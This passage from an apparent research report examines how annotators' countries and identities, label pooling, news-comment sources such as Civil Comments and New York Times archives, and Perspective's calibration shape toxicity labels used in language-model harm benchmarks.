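In Davani and colleagues' study, people in North America, Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere found less text offensive than people in the other four regions. A pool of North American annotators would therefore tend to miss text that an Egyptian or Brazilian annotator would consider harmful. Jigsaw's original labels don't simply match American opinion, though. They correlated weakly with the majority votes from Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest that this kind of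 pattern comes from crowdwork platforms' reliance on workers in the Global South. If that is right, a classifier's labels can combine an American definition with many non-American judgements. The comparison is loose, however, because Jigsaw had asked about toxicity, not offensiveness.

After rating the comments, participants answered a questionnaire about six moral values. Care (not hurting others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation) helped to account for the regional differences. Regions differ in how strongly people hold these two values, and people who hold them more strongly generally rated comments as more offensive. But this link appeared mainly between individuals within a country. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, while the country's average itself had no significant effect. These findings are correlational,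 and because the questionnaire came last, the comments may have influenced some of the answers.

D3CODE also let annotators say that they did not understand a comment. Annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Some people may have guessed because they were reluctant to admit confusion. That seems more likely than Canadians understanding English news comments less well than Ghanaians or Vietnamese do. If so, part of the regional difference in ratings comes from how people handle text that they only half understand.

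### Borderline texts

D3CODE is a poor guide to how often people disagree in general because of how its comments were chosen. Half were drawn at random, with more weight given to comments that had divided Jigsaw's original annotators, and another 40% mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion. The regions disagreed most about the comments that mention these identities. For example, one comment mocked Trump supporters for defending a "child predator Christian". Majorities in Latin America, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region found it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. But with as few as three votes per region, one changed vote could reverse a region's majority.

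People disagree less about clear cases. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments and found that people agree more at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Something similar seems to be true between countries. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023) reports that people outside the United States see insults as more harmful than Americans do, especially when the insults damage a family's reputation. But participants in every country studied rated sharing sexual photos without consent as the most harmful.

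A benchmark of death threats would therefore depend little on who labelled it. But strong models no longer fail on the easy cases, so designers often want difficult, borderline text, where the annotators' backgrounds matter most.

### How pooling decides the label

Most datasets keep one label per text, usually the majority's. Suppose that 60% of annotators in country A and 20% in country B would call a certain text toxic. The label then depends on the mix:

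| Share of pool from A | Share from B | Votes for "toxic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% | Toxic |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% | Not toxic |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% | Not toxic |

The label changes when annotators from country A make up three-quarters of the pool, even though no one has changed their mind about the text. Neither answer is a mistake, but the dataset records only "toxic" or "not toxic".

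The NLPositionality dataset has annotators from many countries, but 97% of them come from a single group of culturally similar countries. Many other datasets don't include where their annotators live, so nobody can work out the mix of countries.

The percentages in the table describe the whole pool, but a typical text gets only about five votes. If the designers draw five people at random from the pool with 80% from A, a majority will say "toxic" about 54% of the time, compared with 32% for the even pool. The label depends on both the mix of countries and which five people happen to be drawn, and you can't tell from a single label which of the two decided it.

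Designers can avoid pooling by taking a separate majority in each country, as CREHate does. In the example, the text is then toxic in A and not toxic in B, and designers must decide how the benchmark should treat it. Counting it as harmful if any country's majority objects reduces missed harm but increases over-flagging, which grows with every country added. Requiring every country's majority to object has the opposite effect. Either choice is a judgement about which error is worse, and keeping the separate labels at least lets others see that judgement and choose differently.

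### What share of items depends on culture?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to measure the problem across many datasets. They searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that included both the annotators' demographics and their countries. These include CREHate, D3CODE and a survey in which Jiang and colleagues asked people in eight countries to judge the severity of different harms.

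Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One of the map's two axes runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and participation. The two axes account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the survey's answers. Countries with similar values and histories form zones, even if they are far apart. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone. For some of their analysis, Saakyan and colleagues used the map's four quadrants as larger groups.

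They began by asking whether an annotator's zone helps to predict ratings. Their basic statistical model treats the rating that person *i* gives to item *j* as a sum:

H*ᵢⱼ* = β₀ + u*ᵢ* + v*ⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

Here β₀ is the overall average, u*ᵢ* is how strict the person generally is, v*ⱼ* is how bad the item generally is, and ε*ᵢⱼ* is what remains. The researchers then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally the cultural zone. If the zone improves the fit, it adds information beyond the demographic traits.

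It did so in six of the eight datasets. In CREHate, the zone made a significant difference only after the researchers had accounted for demographics, perhaps partly because Australia, Britain and the United States share a zone. Across all eight datasets, adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by 4.6% on average. The average falls to about 2.7% without CulturalFrames, a dataset of computer-generated images where the reduction was 18.5%. Annotators in each country rated different images in that dataset, so culture is harder to separate from content.

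The next step was to count the items that depend on culture. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if annotators from exactly one quadrant would find it unsafe. The procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows:

1. Count how many people in each quadrant rated the item and how many found it unsafe. Leave out quadrants with fewer than three ratings.
2. From these counts, estimate the probability *H* that a majority of the whole quadrant would find the item unsafe.
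3. For each quadrant, multiply its *H* by (1 − *H*) for each of the others. The result, *S*, is the probability that this quadrant alone would object.
4. If *S* is above 0.5 for one quadrant, the item is culturally sensitive.

The writer of one D3CODE comment, which begins "Disgusting!", asks how many decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five annotators from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found the comment offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. The estimated probability that a majority would find it offensive is 98.4% in the traditional quadrant and 0.2% in the secular one. For these two quadrants alone, *S* is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

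| Dataset | What people judged | Items with enough ratings | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Computer-generated images | 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | Conversations with a chatbot | 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | Social media posts and news comments | 1,562 | 11.1% |
| D3CODE | Online comments | 4,453 | 10.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues' survey | Types of harmful content | 66 | 3.0% |

In three of these datasets, annotators in the quadrant with traditional and survival values were most often the only group to object. They were the only group to object to 60% of the sensitive items in D3CODE and 82% in DICES-990, whose annotators lived in India and the United States. A dataset without such annotators would label these items as safe.

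The figure of about 10% is probably an overestimate. Saakyan and colleagues wanted to avoid missing harm, so on graded scales they usually counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe. Small samples can also make items appear culturally sensitive by chance. If 30% of people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, and three people from each quadrant rate it, the procedure will classify it as culturally sensitive about 17% of the time. Many items had more ratings, which makes this error less common. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7 for *S*, the overall share of sensitive items falls to about 3%. Saakyan and colleagues describe their result as a rough estimate.

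However, the definition excludes some cultural disagreement. An item does not count if two quadrants find it unsafe and two find it safe, or if only one quadrant finds it safe. The share of items on which culture matters in some way could therefore be higher than the share classed as culturally sensitive.

Recruiting people from every quadrant is expensive, so the researchers also tested whether language models could stand in for them. They trained two fairly small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on the ratings, and prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imitate annotators from each quadrant. They compared the models with a rule that always answers "unsafe". The models beat this rule on CREHate and DICES-990 but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. For the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant,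 every model did about as well as the rule or worse.

The trained models were more useful for finding items that need a diverse group of human annotators. When Gemma had to separate culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe, it reached an F1 score of 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the right items and flags few wrong ones. This score beat the yardstick but was about 14% below Gemma's score for telling clearly unsafe items from safe ones. All four models were small, so these results don't show what the strongest models can do, but they are a reason to test any model on each group separately before using it as an LLM judge on behalf of people from that group.

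### Labels from the people under attack

Another way to choose annotators is to ask the people a post is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and Mexicans. It used 2,520 posts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities, and another 4,302 items produced by having GPT-4o write conversations around the posts. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders judged how toxic each item would be to that group.

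Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. So no simple correction, such as raising the threshold for everyone, would bring outsiders' labels into line with members'.

A good part of the 27.5% total disagreement could come from the small number of votes. In CREHate, random groups of five disagreed on 19% of posts, and groups of three are noisier still. The direction of the differences is better evidence that group membership matters, because chance would not make outsiders stricter about one group and more lenient about another. All 828 annotators lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether a Muslim in Jakarta would agree with American Muslims or with non-Muslim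 Americans. Another limitation is that no human wrote the posts.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it against members' judgements. It matched them 75.2% of the time when trained on members' labels, 74.9% with members' and outsiders' labels pooled, and 72.3% with outsiders' labels alone. The test set had 669 posts, so the difference between the first two results is about two posts. In this test, adding members' labels to the pool brought most of the benefit of using only members' labels. However, the test favoured models trained on members' labels because members also supplied the correct answers.

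### Do individuals differ more than countries?

Even if all of these results hold, country may matter less than the individual annotator. For *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), Joni Salminen and colleagues collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same comments from crowdworkers in 50 countries. Differences between countries were highly significant, but ratings varied more between individual annotators.

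In Davani and colleagues' analysis of D3CODE, differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Annotators agree only slightly more, if at all, with people from their own region than with people from other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators in Sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with people from other regions. In the Sinosphere, both figures were 0.09.

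Even experts on their own country differ about what is offensive there. In *XL-SafetyBench*, two native speakers per country rated how culturally sensitive each test item was. Their agreement averaged 0.50, usually considered moderate, on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A benchmark designer who hires only one Indonesian annotator will therefore get that person's opinions along with the country's norms.

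So where someone lives is a weak predictor of how they will label a particular comment. The same is true of the traits in the American studies, where most odds ratios were close to 1. This is a good argument against building a "Brazilian" or "Muslim" annotator profile and treating everyone who fits it as interchangeable.

The larger variance between individuals is a weak argument against diverse pools, because individual differences average out and national ones don't. In D3CODE, individual differences account for 39.5% of the variance in single ratings, and country and region together account for 3.6%. Averaging the ratings of several people from one country reduces the individual component to about 8% of that original variance with five people and 3.6% with eleven, while the component for country and region stays at 3.6%. With five annotators per text, individual differences therefore still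 affect the average more than country and region do. Over a whole benchmark with hundreds of annotators from one place, individual differences mostly average out and the national tendency remains.

The small shares of variance explained by country also measure only a general tendency to be strict or lenient, so they miss cases where a country is strict about one subject and relaxed about another. Egyptians and Canadians could have the same average rating and still disagree completely about a joke on religion. So country can explain about 3% of the variance in ratings while perhaps 3% to 10% of items get a different label from one cultural group. The average may be what matters for a benchmark of general rudeness, but a test about religion or sexuality will contain many more of the items that cultural groups disagree on.

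### Can written guidelines remove the differences?

Companies that buy labels usually tell annotators what to look for. If all annotators follow the same rules, where they live might not matter, and the labels would reflect the norms of the company that wrote the rules.

D3CODE tested whether giving annotators a definition reduces regional differences. Half of the participants saw a note that defined extremely offensive language as rude or vulgar words meant to insult a person or group, and the other half used their own idea of offensiveness. The F value, which measures the size of regional differences relative to noise, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. The definition apparently narrowed the gap somewhat, but the regions still differed significantly. In CREHate, every annotator read the United Nations' definition of hate speech and saw examples before starting, but the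 countries' labels still differed on nearly half of the posts.

Neither is a strong test of guidelines. The D3CODE note defined only the top of the scale, and it used words like "impolite", which annotators interpret by their own standards of manners. Commercial instructions can be much longer, with many worked examples and exams. The annotators in the study by Goyal and colleagues had to answer 75% of 50 screening questions correctly, and they saw an explanation after each wrong answer. This may be one reason the three pools gave such similar ratings on average, although the annotators were also all American and aged 18 to 35.

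A screening test can also exclude annotators for their opinions. Someone who finds a practice question harmless when the client considers it toxic is marked wrong, and after enough such answers is removed from the study. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people out of their screening questions, to avoid teaching annotators a "correct" answer on the point they wanted to study. A company with a deadline has less reason to be so careful, because disagreement costs it money. It could recruit in 20 countries and still get labels that reflect the views of its head office, and high agreement among its annotators would mostly show that they had learned the client's rules.

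## What does text from news sites and their comment sections bring with it?

News text affects harm benchmarks in three ways. Reader comments are used to train the classifiers that score language models, articles supply sentences for models to continue, and newspaper prose has helped to define "good" text when developers choose training data. The comments probably matter most, because any benchmark that uses Perspective depends on them, even if it tests other kinds of text. Many of the comments came from North American news sites that screened comments or discouraged rude ones, so a classifier trained on them learns what counts as a normal argument on those sites.

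Jigsaw worked with three large collections of English comments:

| Text | Size | Source and years | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times comments | 16 million | One American newspaper, from 2007 | The paper's moderators |
| Civil Comments | About 2 million | About 50 news sites, 2015–2017 | Crowdworkers |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | About 160,000 labelled comments | English Wikipedia, 2001–2015 | Crowdworkers |

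### The New York Times comments

The Times gave Jigsaw its comments, along with the tags moderators had attached to those they rejected. Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw used this data to build eight of Perspective's attributes. Some detect aggression, such as attacks on the article's author or another commenter. Others, such as "incoherent" and "unsubstantial", detect comments the newspaper considered too poor to publish. "Likely to reject" estimates whether a Times moderator would have rejected the comment for any reason.

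These attributes are separate from the toxicity score that RealToxicityPrompts uses, which Jigsaw trained on crowdworkers' labels. But Rauh and colleagues list the Times among the sources of Perspective's training comments, so its readers' writing may have influenced the toxicity score even if its moderators' tags did not. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Jigsaw never fully disclosed the contents of the main training set.

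Busy moderators used the tags as a working tool. Bassey Etim, who ran the comment desk, told Rieder and Skop that moderators used a single tag, "inflammatory", for most of the comments they rejected. They would probably have used more specific tags if they had known, ten years earlier, that someone would train a classifier on their tags.

The moderators also followed house rules that outsiders would struggle to guess. According to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017), they examined around 11,000 comments a day under an internal document whose rules had changed over time. Nieman Lab's reporter, who writes about journalism for a living, took the paper's moderation quiz and got only one answer "correct". This suggests that the norms in the Times's archive are those of one newsroom more than of the United States. These norms have still spread to other news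 outlets, which use "likely to reject" to pick out high-quality discussion.

The archive also depends on which articles the Times opened to comments. Until June 2017, readers could comment on only about 10% of articles. The Times then aimed for 80%. Poynter (2017) reports that the rest would probably stay closed, including some breaking news, where readers might speculate about who committed a crime, and obituaries of notorious people, whom readers might mock. The archive therefore has few comments on some of the stories most likely to attract harmful ones.

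Researchers who collect comments from the Times website get a narrower sample than Jigsaw did, because moderators screen comments before they appear (Engaging News Project, *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*). For example, *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) uses 10,000 comments from the website, half from political sections and half from others. Any measure of incivility in that sample covers only comments that moderators approved.

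### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was commenting software that news sites paid for. Its founders, Aja Bogdanoff and Christa Mrgan, set out in 2015 to make online discussions more civil, and asked commenters to do much of the moderating. DeJarnette (2016), in *Insights From the Launch of 'Civil Comments' at Willamette Week*, describes how this worked at the software's first client, a weekly paper in Portland, Oregon. Before submitting a comment, the writer had to rate four comments, including their own, for quality and civility. Other users then rated the new comment.

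In the first weeks, users blocked only about 2% of comments as uncivil. Bogdanoff had expected many more, and said that people were "not even trying to post the really awful stuff". The number of comments also fell by about 20%. The software had therefore affected what people posted before any annotator saw it, since people who expect strangers to rate their civility may write something milder or nothing. Some sites also screened comments in other ways. *Trolls Beware* (2016), an announcement by the Honolulu news site Civil Beat, mentions filters for bad language and name-calling alongside the ratings.

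The company closed in 2017 and left its public comments in an open archive, which Jigsaw then paid crowdworkers to label. According to TensorFlow, a Google software library that distributes the data, the comments came from about 50 English-language news sites "across the world". The known clients suggest a narrower range. *From civil to cesspool* (2017), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that the company was working with about 60 newsrooms, most of them in North America, including Canada's Globe and Mail, Alaska Dispatch News and the Denver Post. National Catholic Reporter was also a client, so the archive probably contains more arguments about the Catholic Church than most comment sections do.

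Price also limited which sites were included. The company charged by the number of comments, and craigmedred.news' *Comment now* (2019) quotes Bogdanoff's later statement that few sites were willing and able to pay for comment software. The archive therefore covers news sites that cared about civility and had a budget for it. It also stops in 2017, so it has plenty of text from around the 2016 American election but none of the insults that came with the pandemic.

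Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, report that 8% of about 1.8 million comments counted as toxic. The rate was much higher for comments that mentioned certain groups:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
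| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

A comment about gay people was thus about three and a half times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. This reflects both how readers of these sites wrote about gay people and how annotators judged what they wrote. A classifier can learn from such data to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity, although 72% of the comments that mention gay people are not toxic. Such a classifier would flag too many comments on a site run by and for gay people, where the word mostly appears in ordinary conversation.

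Jigsaw also decided which groups annotators could look for, giving them lists of genders, sexual orientations, religions, races or ethnicities, and disabilities. The lists left out caste and home region, which may matter little in Denver comment sections but would matter a great deal in Indian or Korean ones. Checking a classifier for bias with these labels can therefore reveal bias only against the listed groups.

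### Wikipedia's discussion pages

Jigsaw's other large source was the pages where Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss what an article should contain. Jigsaw's *Research*, a page that lists its public datasets, describes about 160,000 comments that 5,000 crowdworkers rated for toxicity. Another set has 100,000 comments, with ten judgements each on whether it is a personal attack. Jigsaw also released a classifier's labels for about 95 million comments, which cover every English discussion page from 2001 to 2015. These labels are useful for studying Wikipedia, but they add no new human judgement.

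Wikipedia's editors live in many countries, so its discussion pages are less closely tied to North America than Civil Comments is. But the conversations are unusual because editors mostly argue about sources, deletions and each other's changes, and, unlike a group of friends who tease each other, they have a shared project and written rules of conduct. Together, the news comments and Wikipedia discussions give a classifier many examples of strangers arguing in public in English, but far fewer of people talking in families, game chats or WhatsApp groups.

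### Who writes the comments?

Commenters are not typical even of a site's own readers. Emma Pierson's study of nearly a million Times comments from June 2013 to January 2014 found that women wrote 25% of the comments but made up 44% of the readers (reported in Refinery29, 2014). The Coral Project's *Raising Women's Voices* cites research finding that men outnumbered women by between three and four to one in the comments of the Times and 15 of the world's busiest news sites. Data on commenters' race were hard to find.

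Comment sections pose a problem for a definition of toxicity that depends on who would leave a discussion. The people most easily driven away may never have joined, so their language is rare in the training text. The news site Civil Beat regularly received emails from readers who wanted to discuss a story but feared being attacked in the comments or stalked on Facebook.

A small group of commenters also writes a large share of the comments. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, studied 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, from 2008 to 2020. On average, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.1% of the comments and the least active half wrote 15.0%. The imbalance was greatest for political news and popular stories, and rose sharply during presidential elections.

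Frequent commenters were also significantly more likely to post hostile comments. Kim and Noh measured hostility with a classifier, so this result depends on how accurately the classifier scores the style of heavy users. If it holds, a random sample of comments will make Korean readers look more hostile than they are, because frequent commenters are overrepresented in it. It is hard to check whether Civil Comments has the same problem because the archive leaves out user IDs.

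People who comment on a local newspaper's site may live elsewhere. In 2017 the Post and Courier in Charleston, South Carolina, closed the comments on a story about a shooting after a flood of racist and conspiratorial posts. Its editor told CJR that most of the comments came from outside the paper's area. The Drudge Report, a national site, had linked to its coverage. A researcher who treated those posts as a sample of local opinion would badly misjudge what people in Charleston think.

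### Comments without their articles

People write comments for readers who have just seen the article and perhaps the rest of the thread. Annotators who labelled Civil Comments didn't see the comment that a reply was answering. The version TensorFlow distributes includes that earlier comment for some replies, along with an article ID, but not the article's headline or text.

An annotator's background matters more when context is missing, because people fill the gap with what they already know. Suppose somebody comments "Send him back to Juneau" under a story in the Alaska Dispatch News. An Alaskan will probably guess that "him" is a politician, since Juneau is the state capital. An annotator in Manila might read it as abuse of a migrant. If both saw the headline, they would probably agree.

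*Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (Pavlopoulos et al., 2020), a collaboration between Jigsaw and academic researchers, found that seeing the earlier conversation could make a post seem either more or less toxic. In one experiment, about 5% of posts got the opposite label when annotators had no context. Only 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so mislabeling 5% of its comments could change a large part of the toxic class.

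Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that classifiers performed better when given the context, possibly because context changes the meaning of too few posts for a classifier to learn from. The result is limited to classifiers from 2020. Missing context still matters, because a wrong label stays in the dataset whether or not a classifier could have used the context.

### Articles and web pages as prompts

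Harm benchmarks use journalists' own writing less often. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues mapped, 12 consist of text that designers or crowdworkers wrote for the purpose. Two use tweets, one uses Wikipedia, and two use sentences from the web. One of those last two is RealToxicityPrompts, and a noticeable part of its source text is news.

Gehman and colleagues took the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the collection that OpenAI made to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Users of the discussion site Reddit made the first selection, because OpenAI kept only pages they had linked to, and only if the link had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and a similar share were under 30.

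OpenAI published a list of the 15 websites that supplied the most pages to its own collection. The list included the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and the Huffington Post from the United States, and the BBC and the Guardian from Britain. It included no news organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Smaller sources were presumably more varied. OpenWebText is not an exact copy of OpenAI's collection, but it was built using the same method.

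These outlets also write about the rest of the world. A market trader in Lagos can appear in a prompt, but probably because a foreign correspondent wrote about a bombing or an election there. The sentence is then about her, but its author and intended readers live elsewhere. A model's continuation of that prompt may show whether it writes offensively about Nigerians, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would offend Nigerian readers or how it responds to the way they write to each other.

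News sentences can also score as toxic because of what they report. An article may quote a politician's racist remark or describe a murder, and a model that continues it in the same vein is following the prompt. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news. Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective, which was trained on comments, to select their prompts by toxicity. Half of the sentences they chose scored above 0.5, a far larger share than in ordinary web text.

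News on the web also comes from very different kinds of publication. Gehman and colleagues found at least 272,000 documents from news sites of low or mixed reliability in GPT-2's training data, and less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents. Prompts from a conspiracy site and from the BBC both count as web text, but they reflect quite different norms about what one can say about a minority.

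### Newspaper prose as a standard of quality

News has also influenced which text language models learn from. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell text that it considered good from ordinary web pages. The good text came from Wikipedia, books and the pages that Reddit users had shared, with their large share of news. Each web page then got a score *s* between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept it with a probability that works out as:

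P(keep) = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹

A page that scored 0.9 for its resemblance to the good text had a 42% chance of staying in the training data. The chance fell to 19% at a score of 0.8 and to under 3% at 0.5.

Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested which texts such a filter scores highly. They rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, which they matched with information about each school and its neighbourhood. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. All the texts were English student journalism from one country, so the filter was responding to fairly fine social differences.

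The results are correlations, and students in different places may write about different subjects. A filter that favoured articles on national politics over reports of local football matches could produce much of the pattern even if dialect did not affect its scores. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores did not correspond to other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual reliability or literary prizes. This weakens the argument that articles from richer schools scored higher because they were better.

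GPT-3's filter is now dated, but *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) found related problems in a wider range of tools. The study ran ten filters on websites whose owners had described themselves, for example by job or location. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and filters meant to keep English pages could fail to recognize English from certain parts of the world. These filters don't label text as harmful, but they affect a harm benchmark indirectly by making some people's ordinary writing less familiar to the models it tests.

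### News comments in Korean, German and Croatian

Researchers outside the English-speaking world have also often used news comments, and their datasets show how much the content depends on the local site. For the Korean dataset *BEEP!* (2020), Moon, Cho and Lee labelled about 9,400 comments on entertainment news. Much of the abuse in such comments is aimed at singers and actors, and the annotators marked gender bias separately from all other kinds of bias. Training on this dataset would expose a classifier to many remarks about actresses' looks but perhaps few about North Korean defectors.

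Kim and Noh trained the classifier for their Naver study on another Korean dataset, UnSmile. It has a category for hatred based on the region someone comes from, which made up about 10% of the training data, more than hatred based on age. Jigsaw's identity lists would have missed this category. As with the English data, a model trained on UnSmile might flag harmless comments that merely mention a group, so Kim and Noh had to add neutral sentences.

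Schabus, Skowron and Trapp (2017) released a million German-language posts from the website of the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. Professional moderators labelled nearly 12,000 of them. They marked discriminatory and inappropriate posts, but also posts with feedback for the paper or a personal story, because the editors wanted to find and answer these. The labels therefore partly reflect which comments were useful to the newspaper.

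House rules are most visible in the Croatian data. *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources* (Shekhar et al., 2020) used millions of comments from the daily 24sata, with a record of which rule each blocked comment had broken. 24sata allowed vulgar words if they were a matter of style or not aimed at anyone, so it was more relaxed about swearing than Civil Beat's filters. But it also blocked comments in languages other than Croatian or scripts other than Latin, so even a polite comment in Serbian Cyrillic would break its rules. If designers treated every blocked comment as harmful, a classifier could learn to label Cyrillic text as abusive. Because the dataset records the rule, they can leave those comments out.

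### The case for using news text

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to use news text. It is public, whereas sound ethical rules keep them from using most private conversation. It also has dates and topics, so they can study how language changes with events. The Brazilian news site G1 sorts its comments by subject, and *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* uses more than a million of them, from 18,014 articles, to compare political with non-political discussion, which would not be possible with sentences of unknown source.

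Moderators' decisions are also valuable. A moderator knows the article, the thread and often the regular commenters, and has to answer to readers for a bad decision, whereas a crowdworker usually sees only the comment. But a moderator may reject a comment for being off-topic or legally risky, so a rejection isn't always a judgement about harm. Some datasets include both kinds of judgement, which allows them to be compared. For example, Assenmacher and colleagues (2021) published 85,000 comments from the Rheinische Post, a German regional newspaper, with both the moderators' decisions and labels from crowdworkers.

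Civil Comments could support a similar check on geography. Each comment in the archive has a publication number, so anyone who can match the numbers to newspapers could train a classifier on comments from the American sites and test it on those from the Canadian ones.

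## How does a toxicity classifier score text unlike its training data?

A toxicity classifier scores new text by how closely it resembles comments that people have labelled as toxic. If the text comes from speakers or places that those comments barely cover, the score can be far too high or far too low. Researchers have measured such errors in the Perspective classifier since its first year, and some are large enough to change a benchmark's result. The causes are mostly unknown, because outsiders have never had the full training data.

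### From labelled comments to a score

Rieder and Skop describe how the main toxicity score worked in 2021. Slightly simplified, the process went like this:

1. Crowdworkers rated each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label.
2. A program replaced each word with a long list of numbers, calculated so that words with similar uses get similar numbers.
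3. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, turned these numbers into a score. Training adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible.
4. For a new text, the network applies the same weights. Words and combinations of words that were common in toxic training comments raise the score.

Jigsaw later moved to a multilingual version that works with characters instead of whole words, but it still trained the model on labelled comments.

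Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 English words. Hartmann and colleagues say Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention this limit. The half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts fit within it, but chatbot answers are often longer, and any abuse after the cutoff would not affect the score.

The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, not how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognises as rude can score 0.9, while a veiled threat that few people notice can score 0.3.

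What a given score means also depends on the half-toxic dataset that Jigsaw used for normalisation. Suppose the scores are accurate on that dataset, so that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 are toxic. The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. On a site where only 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds shrink in proportion:

2.33 × (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 0.20

Odds of 0.20 are a probability of about 17%, so roughly five in six comments with this score would be harmless. If only 1% of a language model's outputs are toxic, the probability falls to about 2%, so false alarms make up a larger share of flagged outputs when the model is safer.

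This calculation favours Perspective, because it assumes that toxic and harmless texts elsewhere look like those in Jigsaw's dataset. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found that raw scores from Perspective and another widely used classifier matched human judgements of tweets poorly.

The user then chooses a threshold. Researchers generally pick one between 0.5 and 0.7, and Jigsaw recommended 0.7, according to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023).

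### How an ordinary word becomes a signal of abuse

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted how often certain words appeared in labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The last column below is a rough calculation from their figures. It uses the share of comments in their test set that were toxic, 9.6%, so the value for "gay" is 9.6% × 3 / 0.5.

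| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

Training adjusts the classifier to match the labels more closely. If most comments containing "gay" are toxic, the classifier can reduce its total error by raising the score whenever the word appears, even though the word itself is harmless. The half-toxic normalisation makes this effect stronger. On these figures, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of the others. In an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, a classifier that used only this word would score every comment containing it at 3 / (3 + 0.23), or about 0.93.

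A real classifier also uses the other words in a comment. In a long comment, these can outweigh a single identity term, but a short comment has few of them. In an example from Jigsaw, a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. A plain definition of a Muslim as someone who follows Islam scored 0.46, just under the usual thresholds.

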